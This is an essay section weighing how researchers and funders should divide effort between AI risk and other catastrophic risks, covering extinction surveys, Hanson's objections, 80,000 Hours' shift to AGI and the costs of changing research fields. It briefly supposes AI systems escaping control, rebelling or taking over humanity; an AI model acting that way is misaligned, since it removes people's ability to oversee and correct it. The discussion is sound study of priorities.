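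Value drift reduces the stakes of AI risk, but it also reduces those of other catastrophes. Suppose that by our standards a future under AI that has escaped our control is worth 10 out of 100, and extinction is worth 0. If human values would otherwise stay close to ours, the future might be worth 90, so losing control would lower its value by 80 points and extinction in a pandemic by 90. If our descendants' values would drift so far that their future is worth only 20 to us, those losses shrink to 10 and 20. The stakes of AI risk fall from about nine tenths of the pandemic's stakes to half. In this example, someone who accepts Hanson's whole argument should give AI a smaller share, but nowhere near zero.

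Hanson also points out in *AI is Acceleration* that we don't know which physical systems are conscious, so AIs that replaced us might feel nothing. That could make AI much worse, because there might be nobody left for whom the future could go well, whereas even very strange human descendants would probably still have experiences.

### One chance in four, according to 59 people

Respondents to the summit survey also estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The median estimate was 25% and the mean was 34%. The middle half of the estimates ranged from 14% to 50%.

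This is useful for learning what leaders in the field believe, but it is weak evidence about the risk itself. People who think AI is harmless rarely become leaders in AI safety, the organizers chose whom to invite, and the published results include only the answers of people who agreed to share them. A critic guessed that the invited group represents about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety.

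The question also combined extinction and disempowerment, which people may judge very differently. One respondent put extinction below 10% but thought there was a significant chance of disempowerment, which might not be bad. Another didn't count it as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on the future. The question didn't mention AI, so the 25% isn't strictly an estimate of AI risk, although these respondents probably had AI mainly in mind.

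Other groups disagree far more widely. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the middle 90% of experts' and superforecasters' estimates of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 ran from about one in a million to 37%, excluding seven people who answered zero. In *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, Hanson told Richard Hanania that the chance of a sudden AI takeoff ending the world was less than 1%. He still expected artificial descendants to rule the planet eventually and to be quite unlike us.

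Jerry Kaplan, an AI expert who teaches at Stanford, is more dismissive, telling Mounk in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All* that he would rank extinction from AI with aliens landing tomorrow. He thinks the fear comes mainly from science fiction, whereas biological warfare and nuclear war are risks that we really understand. At the other extreme, one of the researchers behind *Gradual Disempowerment* says in an essay from Imagining the Digital Future (2026) that complete disempowerment and extinction could be more likely than not, and calls for an international ban on building more powerful AI.

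A very high estimate of the risk doesn't by itself justify more people. Someone who is 90% sure of catastrophe but thinks only a worldwide ban could prevent it would expect another technical researcher to have little influence, so the weight for that work may be small. In the survey, only 15% of respondents named technical AI safety research among the areas that most needed significantly more resources. It ranked tenth of 14, behind areas such as advocacy, policy and relations between China and the United States.

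### Do short timelines make other causes pointless?

Someone who expects human-level AI within a few years might think that work on any other cause is wasted. In 2025 researchers at Rethink Priorities, which studies several of those causes, examined three arguments for this view. The first is that AI that shares our goals will solve the other problems. The second is that AI that doesn't share them will kill us, so the other problems won't matter. The third is that AI will change the world so much that we should save our resources until things settle down.

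Their reply to the hopeful argument is that intelligence can't remove every obstacle. AI may well invent a better vaccine, but a government still has to pay for it and people have to accept it. AI will also help both sides of some conflicts, since it can help a government detect a new pathogen and help a terrorist make one.

During the Cold War, the argument from doom would equally have implied that people should work only on nuclear weapons. If AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone, work on other causes still matters in the other 90% of cases. Against waiting, the researchers note that experts leave a field when it stops hiring, and that the uncertainty that undermines plans for other causes undermines plans for AI too. They also cite Bertrand Russell's 1951 prediction that, unless something quite unforeseeable happened, humanity would by the end of the century be extinct, reduced to barbarism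 or under a single world government.

These replies show that the other causes have some value, which few people dispute. A commenter made the stronger objection that AI may outweigh them. Another suggested that AI might reduce the value of other work by 50 to 90 percent. The researchers answered that AI can also raise the value of other work. If a lack of knowledge is the main thing stopping people from making biological weapons, and AI supplies that knowledge, then controlling the ingredients becomes more valuable.

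So short AI timelines should change how much weight other causes get, but project by project. A ten-year plan to train specialists loses much of its value if AI can do their jobs in seven years, while a stockpile of protective equipment keeps its value and may become more important.

### Neglected subjects within AI

MacAskill now works at Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. He looks for problems that are about as important as an AI takeover or an engineered virus but get much less attention. He starts from the possibility that AI will produce a century of technological progress in a decade. If the last century had gone that fast, the bombing of Hiroshima would have come about three months after the start of the Manhattan Project, and the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted little more than a day. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the crisis, thought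 a much shorter deadline would probably have led to more aggressive decisions.

Power concentration is one such problem. A dictator has always needed soldiers and officials who might refuse an order, and AI that did their jobs could remove that limit. In the summit survey, 43 of 59 respondents wanted more resources for work on AI-enabled takeovers by humans, the most support for an increase in any area. Respondents leaned slightly toward reducing resources for work on takeovers by AI itself, mostly because of those with later timelines. The survey's critic noted that well-known people had promoted concern about human takeovers in memos to attendees. The organizers replied that attendees had voted for those memos and that many would have thought about these questions before the survey.

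Digital minds are another. AI companies are trying to build systems as capable as humans, and MacAskill says that even as a moral philosopher he has no clue what a good society with trillions of AI beings would look like. In another interview with Wiblin, he proposed training these systems to avoid risks, paying them for their work and creating institutions through which humans can make credible contracts with them. An AI that can earn something by cooperating has less reason to rebel, so this work could reduce AI risk even if AIs turn out to have no experiences.

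The case for space governance relies on the same acceleration. If one country or company gets decades ahead in technology, it could claim resources in space before others can compete or agree on rules, and that claim might last for a very long time.

One objection is that people could leave these questions to a superintelligent AI that shares our goals. This is a new version of the argument for waiting, and MacAskill accepts it for many problems. It doesn't apply to decisions made before such an AI exists or decisions that nobody can reverse afterwards. For example, good advice to everyone else would come too late if a small group had already seized power.

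As evidence that early work can help, he cites the seminars for Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which he attended in 2012 and 2013. He found them frustratingly speculative, but the ideas became very influential. This is only one example, and the ideas' influence doesn't show that they did good. But only about 20 to 100 people study digital minds under the strict definition, and 10 to 50 study space governance, so a few more could easily make a difference. They would also explore different futures, as Hanson wanted, though AI is part of all of them.

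### Has anyone cried wolf?

Hanson worried that early alarm about AI would make people ignore a later, justified warning. He distinguished between saying that a pipe in a nuclear plant could break and saying that it will break soon, because only the second claim damages your credibility if the pipe holds. Byrnes answered that nearly everything he had read on AI safety was careful to say that nobody knows when advanced AI will arrive, though he conceded that many people in the field privately expected it fairly soon.

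The closest thing to a false alarm since then is probably *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027 and may then destroy humanity. Wiblin says in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* that the excitement ran somewhat ahead of what people believed. Even the scenario's writers expected superhuman AI programmers about a year and a half later than in their story. A critic complains in *I don't think the probability of AGI this year is above 10%* that many inputs to the underlying model were the writers' own guesses, and that 80,000 Hours spent $160,000 promoting the scenario in a video.

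Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's writers, later said that progress had been somewhat slower than it described. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* reports a revised forecast of autonomous AI research in the early 2030s and superintelligence around 2034. This looked like the start of the disappointment Hanson had predicted, but AI improved quickly again in 2026 and the mood reversed. Schubert's *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* (2026) argues that even people with cautious instincts may no longer have good reason to expect human-level AI to take a long time.

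The warnings also didn't stop people outside the field from listening. In *Alignment Cuts Both Ways*, Degroot (2026) writes that machine intelligence could be far more important than any other issue of our time, even though he has just started a website about climate change. Washington has a new AI czar who leads a task force. We can't know whether more people would have listened if fewer had championed AI risk, but the damage seems smaller than Hanson feared.

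He was wrong about who would get the blame. In 2019 he thought people would say the computer experts had exaggerated, and that effective altruism was too obscure to be worth attacking. In October 2026, Zvi described a campaign of personal attacks on people and groups connected with AI safety, with effective altruism as the main target. So the fans did put the movement's reputation at risk, but more by making it prominent than by being wrong about dates.

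The progress of 2026 supports only part of what they said. It shows that people who expected powerful AI soon were more right than those who expected it in a century, but not that such AI will cause a catastrophe. Someone who treats a solved mathematics problem as proof of catastrophe could still lose credibility the way Hanson described.

### The rule with a sceptic's and a believer's numbers

To apply the rule, we also need weights for the other causes. The 3% for an engineered pandemic is Toby Ord's estimate of the chance that one causes an existential catastrophe. The 5% for nuclear war is the figure Shulman and Thornley used for the chance of a full-scale war. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear weapons at 0.1%, so nuclear war has lower stakes in the table. We invented the rest of the table, measuring stakes and influence relative to those of an engineered pandemic.

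| Cause | Probability this century | Stakes | Influence | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Engineered pandemic | 3% | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Nuclear war | 5% | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| Slow cultural decline | 30% | 0.2 | 0.25 | 1.5 |
| Everything else, including digital minds and space | 20% | 0.2 | 0.25 | 1 |

These weights add up to 6.5. For AI risk, let stakes and influence both be 1, so its weight is its probability in percentage points. The sceptic uses 1%, close to Hanson's limit for a sudden takeoff, and the believer uses the summit's median of 25%. Ord's estimate of 10% lies between them. The next table divides people in proportion to the weights (for logarithmic returns) or to their squares (for *a* = 0.5).

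| Estimate of AI risk | AI's share, logarithmic returns | AI's share, *a* = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sceptic, 1% | 13% | 7% |
| Ord, 10% | 61% | 88% |
| Believer, 25% | 79% | 98% |

AI's measured share of future thinkers in 2026 is between 41% and 90% under the strict definition. The sceptic should find even 41% much too high. The believer should find the measured share about right with logarithmic returns, and too low with *a* = 0.5. A sceptic who also shares Hanson's 2019 timeline might cut AI's influence to a tenth, which would lower its share under the rule to less than 2%.

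We can also run the calculation in reverse to find the risk that would justify a given share. With logarithmic returns, a 41% share is right if the risk is about 4.5%, and a 90% share is right only if the risk is nearly 60%. Hanson's one chapter in twenty would be right if the risk were about a third of a percent. A quarter of academic papers on catastrophic risk focus on AI, which would be about right if the risk were 2%.

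The shares of money are harder to justify with these weights. Coefficient Giving's AI program received 84% of the funder's money for AI and biosecurity in 2025, which fits a risk from AI of about 16% if the two causes are otherwise alike. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave AI 92% of its money for AI, biosecurity and other catastrophic risks, which would require a risk from AI of 46%. But a single funder should fill the gaps that other funders leave, so its spending doesn't have to match the ideal division. Governments already spend far more on preventing pandemics and nuclear war than on AI safety.

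Changes to the other causes matter less than the estimate of AI risk. If AI leaves the other causes with only 30% of their value, the believer's share for AI rises from 79% to 93%. If AI instead doubles the danger from pandemics, the share falls to 72%.

Someone who can't decide between the sceptic and the believer should average their probabilities rather than their shares. If each is equally likely to be right, the risk is 13% and AI's share is 67%, well above the 46% you get by averaging the shares. With 90% confidence in the sceptic's estimate and 10% in the believer's, the risk is 3.4% and AI's share is 34%, which is far more than one chapter in twenty but still below the lowest measured share under the strict definition.

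## Moving people from one cause to another

Under the strict definition, there are about 1,650 people on AI risk and 710 on all the other causes combined, so AI's share is 70%. Lowering it to 50% would mean moving 470 people out of AI, or finding 940 newcomers who all choose something else. Raising it to 79% would mean moving about 210 people into AI. Moving someone changes the shares more than recruiting someone does, but it is harder, because people already in a cause have a subject, a reputation and colleagues there.

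### Why the division drifts

Nobody assigns future thinkers to causes, and their reasons for choosing one often have little to do with where they would add the most.

Academics have to impress other academics, and Hanson has long argued that they choose subjects in which they can show off their ability. The economist Kyle Myers argues more mildly in *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019) that rewards for prestige and for being first may lead scientists to prefer work other than what society needs. A mathematician can impress colleagues with a theorem about how AI agents should make decisions, because they can check the proof, but it is much harder to impress anyone with a scenario about asteroid mining in 2150.

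A small number of funders decide which jobs exist. Todd (2024), in *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape*, reported that money had become even more concentrated in Open Philanthropy since the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a major donor. He thought $1 billion could be worth several times as much in an independent foundation as it would be if added to Open Philanthropy. A reader objected that this would be true only if Open Philanthropy chose its grants very badly. Todd replied that if the movement has $20 billion to give away, a second opinion that improves its decisions by 10% is worth $2 billion. The 10% is a guess, but a single team is bound to have some blind spots.

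A cause can go short of money after a funder leaves, even when the largest funder has plenty and sees some value in the cause. The MacArthur Foundation announced in 2021 that it would leave nuclear policy, because it had hoped for a major change in policy and no longer saw a way to achieve it. By 2024, Todd thought nuclear security might be getting only about $30 million a year in philanthropy. A reader asked why Open Philanthropy didn't double that, since it could easily afford to. Todd leaned toward thinking that AI and the worst biological risks were still more pressing. He added that Open Philanthropy had too few staff to take on small grants in new areas, and that nuclear security would suit a medium-sized donor.

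Salaries are higher in causes with more funding. In May 2026, Koehler of 80,000 Hours advertised jobs at the organization, which now concentrates on AI, at $90,000 to $253,000 a year. Todd's $30 million for all of nuclear security would pay about 120 people at the top of that range, with nothing left for other expenses.

People also follow their friends. When the 2024 EA Survey asked what had most increased people's ability to do good, the most common answer was "personal connections", according to 80,000 Hours, which came second. This doesn't push people toward any particular cause, but it preserves whatever division already exists. Suppose AI has 70% of the people and should have 40%. If a fraction *f* of newcomers join causes in proportion to the people already there, and the rest divide themselves ideally, then by the time the field is *g* times as large, the excess has shrunk to

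30 × *g*^(−(1 − *f*)) percentage points.

With *f* at 0.8, AI still has 59% after the field has grown tenfold. If nobody followed friends, it would have 43%.

Todd's notes on this drift toward AI draw on more than 25 conversations he had at two meetings in early 2024, mostly with senior people in the field. The people he spoke to reported a big increase in the number of people working on AI safety. Some were new, and others came from organizations that had shifted their efforts, such as Rethink Priorities, which was starting an AI policy think tank. Some groups that used to recruit for effective altruism had switched to AI safety because it attracted more people. Todd's impression was that over 60% of the movement's resources for catastrophic risks now went to AI or its consequences, and that even people in biosecurity were focusing on its overlap with AI.

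He also thought people were better divided among causes than before, since neglected opportunities had become harder to find. That is weak evidence, because senior people in a field are unlikely to notice a subject that none of them works on. One reader pointed out that all but three of his points were about AI and asked for some variety.

### What it costs to move

In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) estimated how much money it takes to draw scientists to a different subject. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) mostly funds projects that scientists propose themselves, but it also holds competitions for research on narrow topics, such as therapies for opioid abuse, and sets aside roughly $2–3 million for each. For 453 of these competitions from 2006 to 2009, Myers measured how closely the topic matched the earlier publications of scientists who might apply, and looked at who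 applied. Myers could then infer how much money would make up for a change of subject from how scientists chose between larger competitions slightly outside their subject and smaller ones within it.

Myers found that scientists needed four times as much expected funding to accept a project one standard deviation less similar to their past work. In an earlier version of the paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), he put this at an extra $1 million a year. One standard deviation is a small step. Myers gives the example of a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys and lists three possible next projects, each one standard deviation further from that work than the last. All three are still about viruses. He estimated that a 30% change of direction would take about $4 million, much more than any common NIH grant.

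Scientists responded to money, but far less than to familiarity with a topic. *Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that being among the 1% of scientists closest to a topic had about 100 times as much effect on whether a scientist applied as being at the 80th percentile.

Myers compared grant applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated budget limits at the NIH. Winners published more, and closer to the topic of the competition, but both effects faded after four to five years. But the competitions also attracted more productive scientists, which may more than repay the extra cost.

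NIH staff told Myers that they use these competitions to fill gaps where they have no active grants. Some of the price may therefore compensate researchers for taking on an unattractive topic rather than for switching topics. This makes the study more relevant to far-future causes, which are often neglected because they are unattractive.

*The pivot penalty in research*, published by Hill, Yin and colleagues in Nature in 2025, found that the further people moved from their earlier work, the less impact their new work had. The study covered millions of papers and patents. For papers, it measured the size of a move by comparing the journals that researchers cited with the journals they had cited before. About 7% of the papers closest to their authors' earlier work were among the 5% most cited in their field, compared with about 2% of the papers furthest from it. The penalty appeared in nearly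 every field, and among researchers who turned to COVID-19 in 2020.

An evaluator of an earlier version, in The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), thought that the study neglected the benefits of moving and that the timing of rewards might explain part of the result. *Become a better you* (2021) reports the opposite pattern. Among more than 14,000 scientists, those who changed direction more were more likely to gain citations, and gained more of them, and moving into fashionable fields didn't explain this. But that study covers only people who succeeded in their new field. Both results could be right if a move usually hurts at first and the people who get through it do well.

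People lose much less by moving at the start of a career. Xiang, David and colleagues (2026), in *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*, analyzed all 171,347 applications to doctoral programs at a large American university from 2013 to 2023. In 38.5% of them, the applicant wanted to change subject. After allowing for grades and other differences, a change of average size lowered the chance of admission by 0.8 percentage points, from 15.0% to 14.2%, the same effect as a drop of 0.06 in grade average on a four-point scale. Students who had changed subject also took longer to finish, graduating at a rate 10.7% lower at any given time, but they published about as much as the others and were cited about as often.

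### From laboratories to the far future

A biologist who changes subject may need new equipment, and a single piece often costs more than $100,000. Someone who moves from AI policy to space law mostly needs books and time, so the sums in Myers's study are probably too high for most future thinkers. The other obstacles he describes still apply. People see new problems through the ones they already know, and they value their colleagues' good opinion. The second obstacle may even be greater in a movement where colleagues are also friends and housemates.

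Citations are also a poor measure of the loss. Someone whose papers get less attention after a move may still do more good, if the new cause has so few people that almost anything they find is useful. In the earlier example with 1,000 people, joining the smallest cause was worth 2.8 times as much as joining the largest if returns were logarithmic, so moving from the largest to the smallest would be worthwhile for anyone who kept more than 36% of their productivity. Hill and colleagues' drop from 7% to 2% leaves slightly less than that, but it compares the nearest papers with the furthest, and few people need to move so far. With *a* = 0.5, joining the smallest cause was worth only 0.7 times as much as joining the largest, so the move would not have been worthwhile even for someone who lost no productivity.

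When people change causes, how similar the new work is to the old matters more than what the cause is called. An AI safety researcher can use most of what they know if they start studying digital minds, but little of it if they start on asteroids. General skills also transfer more easily than specialist knowledge. 80,000 Hours' *How to Pivot to AI Safety Without Restarting Your Career* is by someone who used to write about religion and medieval history and found that the same skills worked for AI. According to the article, young academics can hardly change subject without hurting their chances of an academic job, but tenured professors can do so without much risk.

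### 80,000 Hours concentrates on AI

Robert Long had hoped that 80,000 Hours' career advice could send young people toward more varied futures. But in early 2025 the organization announced in *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* that it would concentrate on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

It had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, but its staff had come to expect AGI much sooner. They thought it was plausible by 2030, which was far earlier than most of them would have predicted five years before, and that people could still influence the laws and norms around it. They also felt they had too few writers and researchers to cover AI properly along with everything else. In January 2026 they softened "by 2030" to "within the next decade", because they now thought AGI was more likely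 to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030.

In its announcement, the organization called the change a bet that might fail. It said it would do little or no research on careers in other causes, and that those causes would become more neglected as a result. It hoped someone else would start, for example, a careers service for biosecurity and nuclear security.

80,000 Hours kept its older material on causes other than AI. In September 2026, the menu on its page *How to use your career to mitigate AI risk* still led to pages on pandemics, great power conflict, factory farming, global health and climate change, as well as digital minds and space governance. But all twelve newsletter posts in its *Archive* from late September to the end of November 2026 are about AI. The job board still lists jobs outside AI, but staff spend less time looking for them and may miss smaller organizations.

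The main objection came from a reader who liked the new direction but wanted it under a new name. The reader argued that 80,000 Hours had spent thirteen years building a trusted website for people who hadn't chosen a cause, and that smaller groups couldn't quickly replace it. The reader also said that if AI is five years away, the world needs its nuclear and biosecurity experts at their best now, whether or not they believe in short timelines. 80,000 Hours replied that a separate site was still possible, but that its existing one didn't reflect how urgent its staff thought AI was. It agreed about the experts, and said that work on nuclear or biological risks was within its new scope if it helped AI go better. It also conceded that it might lose some of its old audience, which could reduce its influence on AI.

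Vox's *Don’t let AI fears of the future overshadow present-day causes* raised a broader objection in 2023, before the decision. It argued that AI was no longer neglected, and that effective altruists had been able to help with it early only because they used to look for problems that seemed weird. 80,000 Hours (2026) answers that a few thousand people is still very few compared with the millions who work on conventional social problems. This is a fair defense of working on AI, but it doesn't explain who will find the next problem that seems weird.

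The reported results mostly measure activity. In a review from September 2025, 80,000 Hours reported that people had already spent more than twice as many hours with its material that year as in all of 2024, mostly because of its videos. One video, about the *AI 2027* scenario, came out in July and had nearly two million views in its first week.

In early 2026, 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* reported 50 staff and about 181 newly discovered cases of people finding jobs through its job board. Among 45 employers that gave usable answers, the board supplied about a fifth of the top candidates, but it sent more weak ones than in 2024. 80,000 Hours' *About* page says it has supported over 1,000 people in shifting their careers to AI risk. These figures don't show how many of these people would have moved anyway or which causes they left.

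On November 30, 2026, the organization went further. In *It's still up to us in 2027*, Rodriguez asked people working on other important problems to move to AI safety, and to apply for several jobs before Christmas. She thought the world might reach a point of no return within 12 to 18 months. If switching takes three months, someone with a year left has nine months to do useful work, and waiting a month loses more than a tenth of that time. But the leaders surveyed before the 2026 summit gave a median date of 2033 for AI that could do most jobs. With seven years left, a month's delay loses about 1%, and people have time to try a new subject before leaving their current one.

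Rodriguez acknowledged that the move is hard. Her colleagues who advise career changers say that many drop out once they see how much work it takes. She also disclosed that Coefficient Giving is one of 80,000 Hours' largest funders and pays for some of the groups she recommended. The same funder therefore supports both the advice to move and some of the jobs people would move into. If that funder is wrong about AI, 80,000 Hours and those groups are unlikely to correct each other.

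The 2025 decision was reasonable to someone who accepts the believer's numbers, but to a sceptic it made a bad division worse. It may do the most lasting harm to people who haven't decided which of them is right, because they have lost a well-staffed place to compare causes.

### Tools for moving people

| Tool | Most useful for | Sign that it is failing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Career advice | People who already want to change | Most who move would have done so anyway |
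| Earmarked grants | Experienced people in nearby subjects | Grantees rename their old work, or return to it when the money ends |
| Prizes | Problems with a recognizable solution | Only people already in the field enter |
| Fellowships for neglected subjects | Newcomers to a field with no usual way in | Fellows finish, find no job and go to AI |
| Books and talks | Changing what the wider public discusses | Audiences grow, but their questions stay the same |

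Career advice looks like a very cheap way to move people between causes. 80,000 Hours spent about $33 million from 2020 to 2024, or $33,000 for each of the 1,000 people it says it has supported. If only one in ten moved because of its help, each move cost $330,000, still far below Myers's $4 million. But the comparison favors career advice, because advisers mostly talk to people who are willing to move, while Myers studied scientists who mostly weren't. Reaching more people doesn't necessarily help. 80,000 Hours spent $4.8 million on paid marketing over two and a half years, then cut back because the advertisements weren't attracting enough promising people for the money.

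Earmarked grants can move people who wouldn't ask for advice, but the money has to last. A three-year grant for nuclear risk may end just as the researcher becomes useful. Myers knew of no major science funder that pays people to change subject without also expecting new results from them at the same time. A funder could try offering a year's salary for this.

Prizes cost the funder little because the losers work for free. If 50 people each spend three months competing for $100,000, the funder gets more than twelve years of work for half of one well-paid researcher's annual salary. But people without savings or a salary can't afford to enter, and judges must be able to recognize a good answer. A prize could work for a cheap way to grow food after a nuclear war, but not for a description of the year 2150, because nobody can check it yet.

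AI has many fellowships, even for mid-career people. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) lists several for career changers, including a paid one for senior security professionals. Space governance has perhaps 10 to 50 people in the whole field, so fifteen fellows a year would soon outnumber the jobs. A funder should create a few jobs there before starting similar fellowships.

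Of these tools, only books and talks could reach Hanson's hundred thousand fans. 80,000 Hours' video about *AI 2027* had 5.1 million views by September 2025, which suggests that a good story about the future can find a very large audience. But that story was about AI, and nobody knows whether one about cultural drift would do as well. Todd's career guide came out with a major publisher in 2026, with two new chapters on AI. Hindustan Times' *Why traditional career advice is failing Gen Z* called it the most original and helpful of three new career books. Good reviews and high sales don't show that any reader switched causes, so an author who wants to know should ask readers again a year later.

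### A student, a researcher and a funder

A physics student who can't decide between AI safety and nuclear risk would lose very little by changing subject now, and would lose more by changing later. Xiang and colleagues found that a recommendation from someone in the new field might remove about three quarters of the admission penalty, although the result was statistically significant on only two of their three measures. Applicants who had been through an undergraduate research program were also about 8 percentage points more likely to get in, ten times the size of the penalty. The student should spend a summer on a nuclear project with someone who could write her a recommendation. If she likes the work and her supervisor can name a few employers who might hire her, she should probably choose nuclear risk, unless she is close to the believer's view of AI. If she expects human-level AI within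 five years, a six-year doctorate makes little sense for either cause.

Suppose an AI safety researcher with ten years of experience is considering a move to a much smaller cause. He would work at 20% of his present productivity for two years while he learns the subject, and at 60% for the next eight, an average of 52%. If one more person is worth 2.8 times as much there as in AI safety, moving is worth about 1.5 times as much as staying. But if half of his value comes from supervising junior researchers, and the new field has none, moving is worth only about 0.7 times as much. AI safety lacks experienced supervisors more than anything else, so it would lose a lot if he moved.

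Moving to a more closely related subject would suit him better. If he kept 90% of his productivity after switching to digital minds or to the danger that a few people use AI to seize power, the new subject would need to be only 11% more valuable at the margin for the switch to be worthwhile. Todd already suspected in 2024 that the field paid too much attention to AI that pursues the wrong goals and too little to misuse and concentrated power. The researcher could also try the new subject one day a week before giving up the old one.

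The funder has $3 million a year and no strong view about AI. Its budget is a tenth of Todd's figure for all nuclear security philanthropy, but less than 0.3% of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI in 2026. Nuclear risk is the better choice unless the funder has found an unusually good AI project that the large funders can't or won't support. The money could pay 15 people $200,000 a year each, starting with a few experienced researchers from related fields who would otherwise have no paid time to learn a new field.

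The funder should commit for more than five years, because the effects of Myers's grants had faded by then, and should help each group find a second source of money early. Any funder planning to leave a field should tell its grantees several years ahead. Two years after the last payment, the funder can look up what the 15 people are working on and compare it with the work of applicants who narrowly missed a grant.
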